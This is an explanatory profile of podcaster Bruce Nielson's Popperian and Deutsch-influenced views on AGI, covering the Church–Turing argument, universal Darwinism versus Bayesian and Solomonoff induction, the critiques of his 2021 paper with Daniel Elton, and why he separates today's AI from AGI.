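# Bruce Nielson on AGI and AI risk

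## Who Bruce Nielson is and the ideas he starts from

Bruce Nielson is a podcaster and blogger whose approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) draws on the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch. Popper held that knowledge grows by guesswork and criticism. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, built on Popper's ideas. In this circle, "AGI" means only a program that could come to understand anything a human being could. A system that merely does many tasks well does not count. Nielson argues that the laws of physics permit such a program. He has described present-day AI as an exciting field but not a path to AGI, and he questions the assumptions of people who expect AI to bring catastrophe.

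Nielson came to AGI late. As a computer science student he thought the theory of computation "a big waste of time", he recalled in The Millennial Star's *An Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, one of many posts he wrote for Latter-day Saint blogs. On his podcast, *The Theory of Anything*, he credits Deutsch's 2012 essay on AGI, "Creative Blocks", with sending him back to university. He took a master's in machine learning at Georgia Tech to pursue AGI, according to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Critical Rationalism & Religion with Bruce Nielson and Peter Johansen*. His hosts there introduced him as a lifelong Latter-day Saint. He also writes the Four Strands blog. In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Vaden Masrani praised the blog and the podcast before criticising a 2021 paper on induction and machine learning that Nielson wrote with Daniel Elton.

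The podcast started in the spring of 2020 with four episodes in which Nielson explained Popper's theory, as Deutsch interprets it, to Cameo and Carey, who were hearing it for the first time. The listing *Explore every episode of The Theory of Anything* dates the second of these to 21 April 2020. Cameo stayed on as co-host for some years. Peter Johansen, who founded a Facebook group about Deutsch's ideas, is now the co-host. Episodes can last from half an hour to three hours, and the subjects include Star Wars, dieting and UFOs, but Nielson and Johansen say they place a "special emphasis" on intelligence and the search for AGI. A later version of the listing included 141 episodes by June 2026. Deutsch has taken questions twice, at an online gathering in January 2021 and in the hundredth episode in December 2024.

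An idea of Deutsch's connects these varied interests. He picks out four theories as the deepest we have: quantum mechanics, evolution by natural selection, Popper's theory of knowledge, and the theory of computation. He chose them for how much they explain, and he thinks that together they form an early "theory of everything" that would eventually cover morality and beauty as well as physics. These are the "four strands" of Nielson's blog. But in The Millennial Star's *David Deutsch's Four Strands*, Nielson called himself hopeful but unconvinced that Deutsch had enough observational evidence yet.

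### Conjecture and refutation

Popper's view is called critical rationalism. Nielson summarised it in Wheat and Tares' *Kuhn vs. Popper* (2011), a year before Deutsch's essay appeared. In this view, someone conjectures a solution to a problem, a new problem refutes that solution, and a better conjecture replaces it. Over many rounds our explanations come closer to reality, though we never prove any of them.

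Newton's theory of gravitation is the standard example. *Popper's Central Idea* recounts that it had worked so well for two centuries that many people took it for the end point of all possible knowledge. Einstein's general theory of relativity was a rival guess, which implied that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, roughly twice what a Newtonian calculation gave. Stars that close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse. British expeditions photographed them during the eclipse of May 1919 and found shifts near Einstein's figure.

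Popper concluded only that Einstein's theory had survived a test it could have failed. A false prediction shows, by deduction, that something in the theory or the test is wrong, but no number of true predictions shows that a theory is true. Popper remembered that few people around him in 1919 would have said they believed Einstein's theory. He was struck by the contrast with Marxism and psychoanalysis. Physics World's *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* gives the Popperian complaint that their followers found confirmation everywhere. So Popper made the risk of refutation his criterion for a scientific theory.

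Nielson at first thought Popper had got this part wrong. In The Millennial Star's *How We Gain Knowledge*, he argued that an observation that conflicts with a mature theory never overturns it by itself. The measurement may be mistaken, and there is no point in giving up a good theory without another to replace it. Only a better theory can refute a theory, so on this account refuting Newton's theory took Einstein's theory as well as photographs. He called the far-fetched excuses scientists use to defend a reigning theory "apologetics" and observed that they often turn out to be correct.

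### What Deutsch adds

Observing an eclipse can settle a dispute between two theories that make different predictions. Deutsch wants a standard that also works before anyone has run an experiment, and outside science. He proposes that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that every detail is needed and changing one would ruin the explanation. His example is the seasons. The Greeks explained winter by a goddess grieving for her daughter, but a quarrel between two other gods would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped out in this way, and it also implies that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter. When Nielson taught the idea in his fourth episode, his examples of bad explanations were "because I said so" and "fairies did it".

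A commenter on *The Worldview of David Deutsch* objected that the hard-to-vary criterion is a rather subjective version of Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity. Nielson has doubts too. In episode 81 he asked whether our best theories really are hard to vary, and he suggested that the notion is closely connected to Popper's older idea of the ad hoc excuse.

Deutsch's other addition, which matters more for AGI, is the claim that human beings are universal explainers, minds that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. The word "universal" comes from computing, where a general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold, and that a mind past it can eventually understand anything that can be explained.

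This claim is about what people can understand, not how fast or talented they are. Brett Hall, another interpreter of Deutsch, infers from it that everyone has an equal capacity to learn and that people differ only in what interests them. Nielson made the strongest case he could for Hall's argument in episode 54 and turned to criticisms of it in episode 55. He also allows exceptions to universality itself. In episode 48, he argued that dreams, insanity and severe mental disability show that a person can reason to a degree without being a universal explainer. The strongest problem he knew of was the high heritability of psychopathy in some children, which is hard to reconcile with people being free to revise any of their ideas.

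### Why he thinks AGI is possible

Nielson made his four-step case in episodes 9 to 11, in December 2020. Much of the reasoning appears in earlier posts on The Millennial Star.

1. Computation has a ceiling. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and Alonzo Church devised a system of notation that looked nothing like it. Turing showed that each could compute exactly what the other could. Theorists later gave the machine extra tapes, or a two-dimensional sheet to write on, and it could still compute nothing new. That would be a wild coincidence unless there were an upper limit. The Church–Turing thesis is the conjecture that there is one, and that Turing's machine already reaches it.
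2. Nature stays under the ceiling. Deutsch extended the thesis from mathematics to physics: a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Nielson calls this the Turing Principle.
3. A brain is a physical system, and its thinking is a physical process.
4. Therefore some program, given enough memory and time, could do whatever a brain does, including inventing explanations. That program would be an AGI.

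Nobody has proved the first two steps. In The Millennial Star's *The Turing Principle*, Nielson treats them like any scientific theory, as conjectures that have survived testing and are accepted until something better comes along. The stated aim in the notes to episode 11 is to "prove" that AGI is possible, but that word is too strong by his own standard. The physicist Michael Nielsen warns that the second step looks "deceptively obvious".

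The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects that step for minds. He argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no algorithm could establish, so the brain must be using undiscovered physics. Nielson read Penrose hoping to agree with him. "My heart is all Penrose and my brain is all Deutsch," Nielson told a commenter, adding that Deutsch was by far the sounder of the two.

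If Penrose is right and biology does something no electronic computer can, Nielson's fallback is that engineers could build a new kind of computer around the same process. He says something like this has already happened once, when theorists had to widen the original thesis to account for quantum computers. The fallback preserves the claim that people could build a thinking machine, but it concedes that the machine might not be a program for any computer we now have. One reader complained that the thesis had failed and its defenders had changed it so that it could never fail. Nielson answered that this was no different from replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's. That seems only half right, because Einstein's theory gave astronomers something new to look for, while a principle that stretches the word "computer" to cover whatever nature does rules out very little.

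The fourth step also faces a familiar objection, that a simulated waterfall doesn't make anyone wet. Nielson thinks a waterfall and a simulation of it carry out the same computation, and that the line between simulation and reality may not exist. The conclusion about AGI doesn't require going that far, because an explanation is information, and a correct explanation from a simulated brain would be as useful as one from a brain. Whether the simulation would feel anything is a separate question. In those posts, Nielson held the third step less firmly than the podcast argument requires. Writing for fellow believers, he left room for a spirit, or for the "intelligences" of Latter-day Saint doctrine, but insisted that anything able to act on a brain must be physical in some sense.

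If all four steps hold, the argument shows that a suitable program exists among all possible programs, but not how to find it. Copying a brain cell by cell would work in principle, even if nobody understood the copy, but the argument doesn't show whether there is a shorter way. It gives no date either. The "enough time" it assumes could be too long to be practical, and Nielson had just spent episode 10 on problems that computers can solve in theory but probably never fast enough to matter. In January 2021 he invited three computer scientists who share his interest in Popper, Dennis Hackethal, Ella Hoeppner and Thatchaphol Saranurak, to discuss how one might build an AGI, and each brought their own theory.

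### Arguments with his own side

Many of Deutsch's readers argue on X as critical rationalists. Nielson calls them CritRats. He considers himself a critical rationalist too, but he spends a lot of airtime disagreeing with them.

Some of this comes from Nielson changing his mind about Popper. For years he had kept a list of problems with the idea of refutation, like those he raised on The Millennial Star. Then he came across the Popper scholar Danny Frederick and went back to the texts. In March 2022, in episodes 41 and 42, he said that all the problems on his list were pseudo-problems. He said Popper had used words such as "refutation", "falsification" and even "theory" in his own senses, and had misled both admirers and opponents.

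In April 2024 Nielson half-jokingly offered Popper's ratchet as his magnum opus (episode 82). The idea is that when a scientific theory is in trouble, you may repair it only by making it more testable. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, two astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. This excuse was testable because it specified where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Blaming some unspecified disturbance would have saved the theory by making it vaguer. The ratchet therefore allows the apologetics Nielson once defended, provided that the excuse could itself be refuted. In the next episode he argued that deliberately choosing risky theories is what separates Popper from everyday reasoning, and that critical rationalists who forget this go back to reasoning like everybody else.

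Philosophical theories are harder to criticise, because by Popper's definition no observation can refute them. Popper tried to show in *Conjectures and Refutations* that they can still be criticised. Nielson accepts most of his particular arguments but thinks they open what he calls the "Crit Rat Loophole" (episode 92), where you make some slight criticism of the rival views and then declare your favourite the "best theory". He thinks Popper himself was wrong to reject determinism, which Nielson considers a best theory by any fair standard. In episode 93 he proposes applying the ratchet to philosophy too, using a looser version of testability that he calls "checkability". He says that making a theory vaguer to protect it is "worse than dogmatism".

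The universal explainer hypothesis has to meet the same standard. Nielson devoted episode 87 to whether anything could falsify it. A listener, Dan Gish, had asked whether the incomprehensibility of large language models had already falsified it. The published notes do not give Nielson's answer.

By 2026 Nielson was arguing that the CritRats had drifted from Popper, and that some of the drift began with Deutsch's attempt to solve real problems in Popper's account. Nielson and Johansen describe episode 138 as a "sympathetic but rigorous look" at where Deutsch and Popper differ. Nielson identifies four differences: whether theories get closer to the truth, how to distinguish science from non-science, whether criticism can replace testing, and what "refutation" means. Deutsch might accept that there are differences, which leaves the question of whether his changes are improvements. In *The Logic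 of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2016), he offers an "improved" methodology based on Popper's, with everything probabilistic removed, and adds in a footnote that he is not claiming Popper's philosophy entails it.

Nielson disagrees with Deutsch about probability. In episode 134 he worked through the mathematics of a lecture in which Deutsch says that probability, like the flat-earth approximation, is useful but false. He concluded that Deutsch's own reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, and he ended by pleading for someone who understands the argument to show him his mistake. Their longest-running dispute is over what can create knowledge. Nielson spent six episodes on it in early 2024, beginning with a robot whose walking program came from an evolutionary algorithm.

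## How machines learn, according to Popper and to Bayesians

Popper denied that people learn by induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to a general rule. Yet textbooks describe machine learning as induction from data, and machine learning works. A program trained on enough labelled photographs can recognise faces that were not in those photographs. Either Popper was wrong or "induction" has a different meaning in the textbooks.

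Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, say the textbooks mean something else by "induction". What they call Baconian induction, after Francis Bacon, is supposed to lead by logic from "these thousand swans are white" to "all swans are white" and to justify the conclusion. They think no such process exists, but statistical induction does. It estimates from a sample how common white swans are, and it produces useful rules for prediction but not certainty or explanations. Even the predictions depend on a theory about what to sample. In the 16th century, a seemingly proper random sample of European swans would have been 100% white, because the black ones lived in Australia.

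This easily removes the contradiction, and Nielson later called it the least interesting part of the paper, a matter of language. *Knowledge Creation and Induction* (2021), a listener's response to an episode on the same subject, goes further and drops the word "induction". It argues that using observations doesn't make a process inductive, since scientists in Popper's account use them too, but this doesn't explain what the machines are doing.

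### Variation and selection

The answer Nielson and Elton explore comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that every gain in knowledge comes from producing variants and keeping the ones that work. He introduced the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. The theory is also called universal Darwinism. In one of his examples, a paramecium, a single-celled organism, runs into an obstacle and tries one direction after another until it finds an open one, then keeps going that way. This counts as variation and selection even though nothing has reproduced.

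Nielson and Elton also allow variants that aren't random. A program may go through every possibility in order, or use a rule of thumb to decide what to try. Their version has five steps:

1. Start with a problem.
2. Conjecture one or more solutions, which are the variants.
3. Measure how well they solve the problem.
4. Over time, keep the better ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solution is good enough or stops improving.

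A route planner comparing paths fits this description, and so does a chess program comparing moves. So does Popper's scientist.

Deep learning is a less obvious case. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Nielson and Elton describe its training as two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, called gradient descent, the computer measures the network's error, calculates which small change to the weights would reduce it fastest, makes that change and repeats. In the outer search, someone tries different settings, such as the size of each change, and reruns the training. Campbell had described nested processes like this, in which one level of selection drives another. Nielson and Elton also cite work by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, who found that large networks with random weights already contain smaller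 networks that perform well. Picking out one of these smaller networks is a fairly literal form of selection, because no weights are changed.

But Campbell's claim covers all gains in knowledge, so a single exception would refute it. Nielson and Elton looked for one. Their first candidate was the naive Bayes classifier, the method behind many early spam filters. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, and uses those frequencies to classify a new message. The second was linear regression, which fits a line to data. Programmers can find the line by gradient descent, but a formula called the normal equations gives the best line directly.

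For example, using numbers that are not from the paper, both the normal equation and gradient descent can find the w that makes y = wx best fit the points (1,2), (2,4) and (3,6). The normal equation divides the sum of the products xy by the sum of the squares of x, which gives (2 + 8 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 28/14, so w = 2 in one step. Gradient descent starts from a guess, say w = 0, and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce the error, measured here as half the sum of the squared errors. The slope of that error is 14w − 28. Each round multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.05 and subtracts the result from w, giving 1.4, then 1.82, then 1.946. Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to 2.

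Both methods find the same line, but the formula does so without improving on provisional answers. If the fitted line is knowledge, then it seems that a computer can create knowledge without variation and selection, and Campbell was wrong. Nielson and Elton concluded only that he "may be incorrect". They pointed out that the formula becomes too slow to be practical on large problems, so one advantage of trying variants is that it makes them tractable.

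The example also shows a weakness in Nielson and Elton's reading of gradient descent. The computer calculates each value of w from the previous one and never compares rival values to keep the best. With a step size of 1/14 instead of 0.05, it would reach 2 in its first step, by the same division of 28 by 14 that the formula uses. In this small case, gradient descent, the supposed example of evolution, differs from the formula, the supposed counterexample, only in step size. Either the formula is a search that needs one try, or gradient descent is less Darwinian than they think.

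Campbell's own defence was that shortcuts store knowledge that earlier trial and error produced. That may be true, since somebody did have to discover the normal equations, but the claim is then about the algorithm's history rather than the algorithm itself, and it's hard to say what program could count against it.

### Masrani's objections

Vaden Masrani, a critical rationalist who works in machine learning, thought the whole framework was a metaphor, not an algorithm. "Start with a problem" is good advice for a researcher, he wrote, but nobody can program it in Python. His test was whether an implementation of universal Darwinism would differ from the algorithms it is meant to generalise. If it wouldn't, the theory has only renamed them. He compared it to optimisation methods named after jumping frogs and orchestras, which the operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen had mocked for the same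 reason.

Masrani also argued that naive Bayes, the paper's own exception, fits the paper's description. To classify a message, naive Bayes scores both "spam" and "not spam" and keeps the label with the higher score. That involves two variants, a measurement and a selection, so all five steps apply. If even the exception fits, the description is too loose to exclude anything. This is a good objection to the paper's wording, but it concerns how the classifier sorts a message after training. The program learns earlier, by counting words, which involves no rival candidates.

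Masrani's most damaging point was that Nielson and Elton had made it true by definition that their algorithm creates knowledge, because they chose to call the improvement of variants "knowledge-creation". That definition also undermines their case against Campbell, since a formula without variants then can't create knowledge and no counterexample is possible. The test needs an independent definition, and Campbell had one. He wanted to explain all increases in the "fit of system to environment", a phrase Nielson and Johansen quote in their notes to episode 114. By that standard the normal equation does create knowledge, because it reduces the error in the example from 28 to zero.

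Nielson replied in a note on Masrani's page, updated in September 2023. He said Masrani had mistaken him for an advocate of a theory he was testing. "I believed I was refuting it, not endorsing it," he wrote. He said the five steps were a steelman, the strongest version of Campbell's theory he could construct, because other scholars read Campbell's phrase "blind variation" in a way that makes the theory too easy to refute. He added that nobody can program "the class of search algorithms" in Python either, yet computer scientists still find the class worth discussing. He conceded that naive Bayes was a poor example but kept the normal equations as one. He also mentioned a method from the podcast that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

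The paper gives Masrani good grounds for his reading. It introduces the five steps as "our proposed version" of the algorithm, and its abstract argues that universal Darwinism is a better foundation than induction for understanding AI. The conclusion, which follows the counterexamples, repeats this claim. The two halves of the paper are compatible, because a theory can be the best general account available and still have exceptions. But a reader would be unlikely to guess that the paper's main purpose was refutation. Nielson accepted that the wording was probably his fault and asked Masrani to help him fix it.

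Elton conceded more, writing that he agreed "100%" with the criticisms, that they had rushed the paper out, and that universal Darwinism was still too "meta" to yield anything interesting. He hoped it would lead to a theory combining Popper and Bayes.

### What a learner has to assume

Masrani thought there had never been a conflict between Popper and machine learning, and he cited a passage from Popper in support. "I believe in the possibility of inductive machines," Popper wrote in *Realism and the Aim of Science*. He imagined balls rolling out of a pipe past a machine, one every second. The balls are steel or brass, in various colours, and they follow hidden rules. For instance, the steel balls might always come in threes. A machine with a magnet, a colour detector and some counters could discover the rules, because its builders had designed it for the kind of rule that governs this world.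 But it could not find out by induction whether its world is one where induction works.

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) contains a similar argument under the heading "The Futility of Bias-Free Learning". "Bias" here means any assumption that favours some answers over others before any data are seen. A learner with no bias can memorise its examples but has no basis for choosing one prediction over another for a new example.

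*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of Popper's remark about the machine and its world by counting. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and you have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and they divide exactly evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, so counting them gives no reason to prefer the natural guess that 0 also stays the same. Experience of earlier problems doesn't help either, because working out from experience which assumptions to trust is another learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

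In episode 91, in August 2024, Nielson argued that Popper's refutation of induction is the same as Mitchell's argument. Mitchell calls what machines do induction and Popper would not, but Nielson thinks they disagree only about the word. Mitchell's definition of bias supports Nielson. *Inductive Bias*, an essay on the GreaterWrong site, reports that Mitchell defines a learner's bias as whatever you would have to add to the data for its conclusions to follow logically. Someone who has seen one white swan and assumes that all swans are the same colour can deduce that the next will be white. On this account, the learning consists of a conjecture and a deduction, which is how Popper described science. The match is incomplete because Popper's scientists try to refute their conjectures, while a learning program usually keeps its bias until a person changes it.

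Nielson was surprised that critical rationalists don't cite Mitchell constantly, and asked whether anyone else wanted to apply Popper to machine learning in this way. But David Miller, a prominent Popperian, writes in *Machine Guessing I* that machine learning sheds little light on the problem of induction or on how scientific knowledge develops.

Inductivists could turn this argument against Popper by saying that if every learner needs assumptions about the unseen, his method must rely on induction too. A philosopher called Kieren made a claim like this to Nielson, who answered it in episode 128. Nielson complained that Kieren had left "induction" with so little content that nothing could count against it. Masrani had made a similar complaint about universal Darwinism.

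### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Bayesians put their assumptions into a prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. They then update using Bayes's theorem, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If a hypothesis ruled out the observation, its probability falls to zero, so refutation is an extreme case of updating. Bayesian epistemologists treat this rule as the standard for all rational belief. The theorem doesn't specify how to choose the prior.

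In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for every possible problem. The data are written as a string of zeros and ones, and each computer program that could have printed the string gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts for about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. The probability of a string x, written P(x), is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is P(x1)/P(x). Short programs dominate the total, so the prior is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) makes the philosophical case for this prior. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that uses the same prior to predict the consequences of its possible actions, then chooses the actions with the highest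 expected reward. Elton became interested in the 2021 paper because he was dissatisfied with AI safety researchers who treat every intelligent system as an approximation of AIXI.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print anything more. Nielson and Elton think it has worse problems, two of them fatal, though they left the full argument to a later paper. One is the "grain of truth" problem. Updating only moves probability among the hypotheses in the prior, so if the truth isn't one of them, no evidence can add it. The other is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory before Einstein explained why. A Bayesian who was already certain of the observation couldn't raise the probability of Einstein's theory by updating on it, yet physicists rightly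 counted the explanation as a triumph for the theory.

They also object to priors in general. If a prior is too narrow, updating may never settle, or may settle on nonsense. A flat prior can produce overconfidence. A very broad one lets in absurd hypotheses that fit the data as well as sensible ones, a difficulty they trace to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle about the numbers from 0 to 18, one such hypothesis adds (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to x and keeps the remainder after dividing by 19. It agrees with all three observations but turns 0 into 9. Nielson and Elton conclude that people have to find a workable prior by trial and error, which would make every successful use of Bayes's theorem part of an evolutionary process.

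Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, supports them from outside the Popperian camp. He extends an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction program that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which every symbol is one the program gave a probability of a half or less. The program will never learn to predict this sequence, so no program that a computer can run is a universal predictor. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and with a suitable choice of language and time limit, any method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Describing AI systems as approximations of it is therefore almost uninformative. Universal Darwinism and its main rival share the fault that they can describe every learning program.

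Many Bayesians never wanted a universal prior. According to Sterkenburg, the established view is that evidence justifies a conclusion only relative to assumptions, and that no assumptions suit every situation. On that view, the need for a human to supply the prior is not a flaw. To address the grain of truth problem, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism, which she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). It is designed for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment, and it draws on theories of imprecise probability.

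Ebtekar and colleagues have a more direct reply to Nielson and Elton. They let Solomonoff's programs look up everything the observer already knows, so a short program is one that is easy to write given that knowledge. They prove that a rival predictor can do substantially better only if its code already contains information about the data that the observer lacked.

They also show that evolution needs a prior as much as Bayesians do. Suppose each creature in a population is born with a fixed rule for turning numbers into numbers. Each day the creatures face one number, and those that give the wrong answer die. If all possible rules were equally common at the start, the survivors of three days would do no better than chance on the fourth. The calculation is identical to Bayesian updating, with the mix of rules in the first generation as the prior. Conjecture and refutation does no better if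 the conjectures are random, because a guess that has passed every test so far is still no more likely than chance to be right about the next case. Natural selection works because simple rules are more common to begin with.

This takes away most of the advantage that Nielson and Elton claimed over Bayesians on priors. Popperians are no better able to explain where good conjectures come from than Bayesians are to explain where good priors come from. Nielson and Elton still have a point about learners with limited computing power. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that such learners can't adopt a universal prior at the outset and have to build up their assumptions as they go. They add that making one guess after another helps scientists who can't write down their beliefs as a prior.

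That is close to the compromise Elton had added to the 2021 paper. It comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who summed it up in the title of a 2011 blog post, *Induction within a model, deductive inference for model evaluation*. A statistician uses Bayes's theorem to fit a model, then checks its predictions against the data and replaces the model if they fail.

### Probability without Bayesianism

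Deutsch rejects Bayesian epistemology, and he also thinks probability has no place in a fundamental description of the world. He accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of an experiment happens in some universe and nothing is random. On Conversations with Tyler, he said that the proportion of universes in which something happens plays the same role in decisions that probability plays in a theory with real randomness.

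Nielson doesn't follow Deutsch there. A Twitter exchange with Deutsch led to episode 129, on what critical rationalists mean when they say randomness doesn't exist. In a 2026 episode, Nielson worked through Deutsch's mathematics and found that it supported the opposite conclusion. In *The Deutsch Slot Machine*, an episode of The Theory of Anything, he also asks whether the dispute is only over definitions. It may well be. If proportions of universes add up as probabilities do and should guide a gambler in the same way, Deutsch has given a surprising account of what probability is, but he doesn't seem to have eliminated it.

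None of this makes Nielson a Bayesian. A person can think that a coin has a probability of landing heads without thinking that general relativity has a probability of being true. Popper took this position and had his own theory of physical probability. In July 2024 the physicist Ivan Phillips, a Bayesian who admires Popper, came on the podcast (episode 90) and argued that Bayesian epistemology is the correct way to reason. He said Popper misunderstood how to apply probability to it, partly because the theory was less developed in his day. Nielson called this by far the best explanation of Bayesianism he had seen, but said it hadn't converted him. The episode's notes don't include his reasons.

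Popper's own reason was that scientists look for bold theories, and a bolder theory is less probable. "All planets move in ellipses" covers more than "Mars moves in an ellipse", so it could be false in more ways. A Bayesian can agree that bold theories are less probable and reply that nobody has to prefer safer ones. A bold theory starts with a lower probability but gains more when a risky prediction comes true. That seems a fair answer for theories already proposed, but outside Solomonoff's ideal, a Bayesian can't assign a probability to a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

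## Why he separates today's AI from AGI

Nielson has suspected since at least 2018 that AGI depends on explaining where new theories come from. That September, in a Fallible Ideas mailing list thread titled *Interesting Article*, Nielson (2018) described AI as "the ultimate example of Popper's theories". He hoped that a better understanding of Popper would reveal how creativity produces conjectures. He agreed with another member that progress probably required an advance in the theory of knowledge rather than more programming. He also remarked in passing that deep learning was "CLEARLY the wrong path to AGI".

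The other member, who was anonymous, went further and wrote that existing evolutionary algorithms would never produce software like a person, because humans design the score that defines success and the program can't question it. A person can use ideas to criticise other ideas, including ideas about how to think. Nielson disliked the member's manner and left the discussion without answering these points. A few weeks later he apologised for his tone and wrote that the two probably agreed too much for a productive debate.

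In June 2021 Nielson devoted episode 24 to the difference between AI and AGI. According to the notes in *Explore every episode of The Theory of Anything*, the media confuse the two, when all the progress is in AI and all the interest is in AGI. The notes describe AI as exciting in its own right "even though it's not a path to AGI". In January 2022 he argued that even animal intelligence was beyond the machine learning of the time. He drew on the primatologist Richard Byrne, who looks for behaviour that neither inherited programs nor trial and error can explain.

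In episode 58, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Nielson returned to "Creative Blocks", the Deutsch essay that had prompted him to go to university. Like Nielson, Deutsch starts from the view that AGI must be possible, according to Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015). Deutsch then argues that researchers had made no progress towards it and needed a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. In the episode, Nielson asked whether AI was any closer to universal intelligence, and which parts of the essay were "on less solid ground".

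Later in 2023 he reviewed *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Microsoft researchers presented GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI. They used the term to mean a system that does well across many fields, such as law, medicine and mathematics. Nielson uses it to mean a universal explainer, so even perfect scores on their tests wouldn't have shown him that GPT-4 was an AGI. He also covered criticisms of the paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She has warned that exams written for people can overstate a model's abilities, because its training data may include similar questions.

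By 2025, in episode 108, Nielson and his guest Dan Gish were asking whether it "really, truly" made sense to deny that OpenAI and DeepMind were at least an important stepping stone towards human-level creativity. The tone is very different from "CLEARLY the wrong path", but the notes to these later episodes mostly contain unanswered questions, and none records a change of mind. The two positions are also compatible, because deep learning could contribute a part to an AGI, or teach researchers something they need, even if scaling it up never produces one.

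### The walking robot

One reason for separating AI from AGI would be that machines can't create knowledge at all, a view Deutsch comes close to. Nielson calls it the two sources hypothesis, meaning that only biological evolution and human minds create knowledge. If it is true, any knowledge in a trained network must have come from its programmers or from the people who wrote its training data.

Nielson doesn't think the hypothesis fits Deutsch's own definition of knowledge. His main counterexample, taken from Deutsch, is a robot whose walking program came from genetic programming. A computer starts with many candidate programs for moving the legs, runs each one and measures how well the robot walks. It copies the best ones with random changes, discards the rest and repeats. Eventually the robot walks, although nobody wrote the program that controls it.

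Deutsch suspects that the knowledge in such a program comes from the researchers, who designed the robot and chose the instructions available to the computer. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he suggests a stricter experiment that starts from random numbers instead of carefully prepared code. If the robot's walking improved, he would accept that he was wrong.

But Deutsch defines knowledge as adapted information that causes itself to persist. A gene for sharp eyesight persists because it helps the animals that carry it survive and breed. The robot's program persists because it works, so the selection process keeps it. In episode 76, Nielson asked whether constructor theory could rule the robot out. Constructor theory, developed by Deutsch and Chiara Marletto, is an approach to physics that describes the world in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. In the next episode,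 he looked at other candidates, including trade secrets and the immune system, which makes many different antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader.

Animals make the difficulty worse. Deutsch holds that all of an animal's knowledge is in its genes, but he also accepts that some animals have memes, which are behaviours they copy from one another. Nielson pointed out in episode 78 that a meme is by definition knowledge outside the genome.

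Nielson ended the series in March 2024 by proposing a separate theory for the disputed cases, which he called "simul-knowledge", short for a simulacrum of knowledge. His definition of it is just constructor theory's definition of knowledge without any unstated conditions. If that is right, the stated definition covers the robot, and something else must be excluding it.

Deutsch could add the missing condition, but it's hard to find one that leaves exactly two sources. Requiring knowledge to be explanatory would exclude the robot, but it would also exclude biological evolution, because genes don't explain anything. Nielson has also wondered how much of the hypothesis is Deutsch's own. He questioned Deutsch about it in 2022, and Nielson and Johansen describe a later episode that compares what Deutsch has said about knowledge with the "Pseudo Deutsch Theory of Knowledge" popular among CritRats.

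### Open-endedness

A better candidate for the missing condition is open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and interesting things. Evolution went from single cells to trees, bats and people, and human thought has gone from stone tools to quantum mechanics, but the robot's program gets better at walking and then stops improving.

Nielson took up this problem in episode 74, just before the series on the robot. The reading list in Chartable's *Episode 74* includes an article by the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who calls open-endedness a grand challenge that most people have never heard of. Stanley thinks fixed objectives are part of the problem. He and Joel Lehman tried to evolve simulated robots that could get through a maze. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, the robots often got stuck in dead ends near it. When they selected robots that ended up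 somewhere new, regardless of their distance from the exit, the robots solved the maze far more often.

When Stanley came on the podcast for episode 96, Nielson looked for a counterexample to his thesis. He also asked how an algorithm could detect novelty, and whether creativity is a search algorithm at all. In a maze, a program can detect novelty by comparing positions. But a random string of letters is also new, and nobody would find it interesting, so somebody still has to decide what kind of difference matters.

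Nielson uses open-endedness to separate AI from AGI while accepting that machines create some knowledge. A chess program can discover a strong move, but it won't decide that chess has become dull and invent another game. A large language model has a far wider range, but people still chose what its training would reward. The anonymous critic made a similar complaint in 2018 about scores that a program can't question.

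Today's AI may also lack the ability to create explanations. In episode 79 Nielson discussed Deutsch's contrast between inspiration and perspiration, which comes from Thomas Edison's remark about genius. Perspiration is work that we could in principle automate, such as trying thousands of materials for a light bulb filament. Inspiration is having the idea that makes the trials worth doing. Nielson asked whether an algorithm for inspiration would itself use perspiration.

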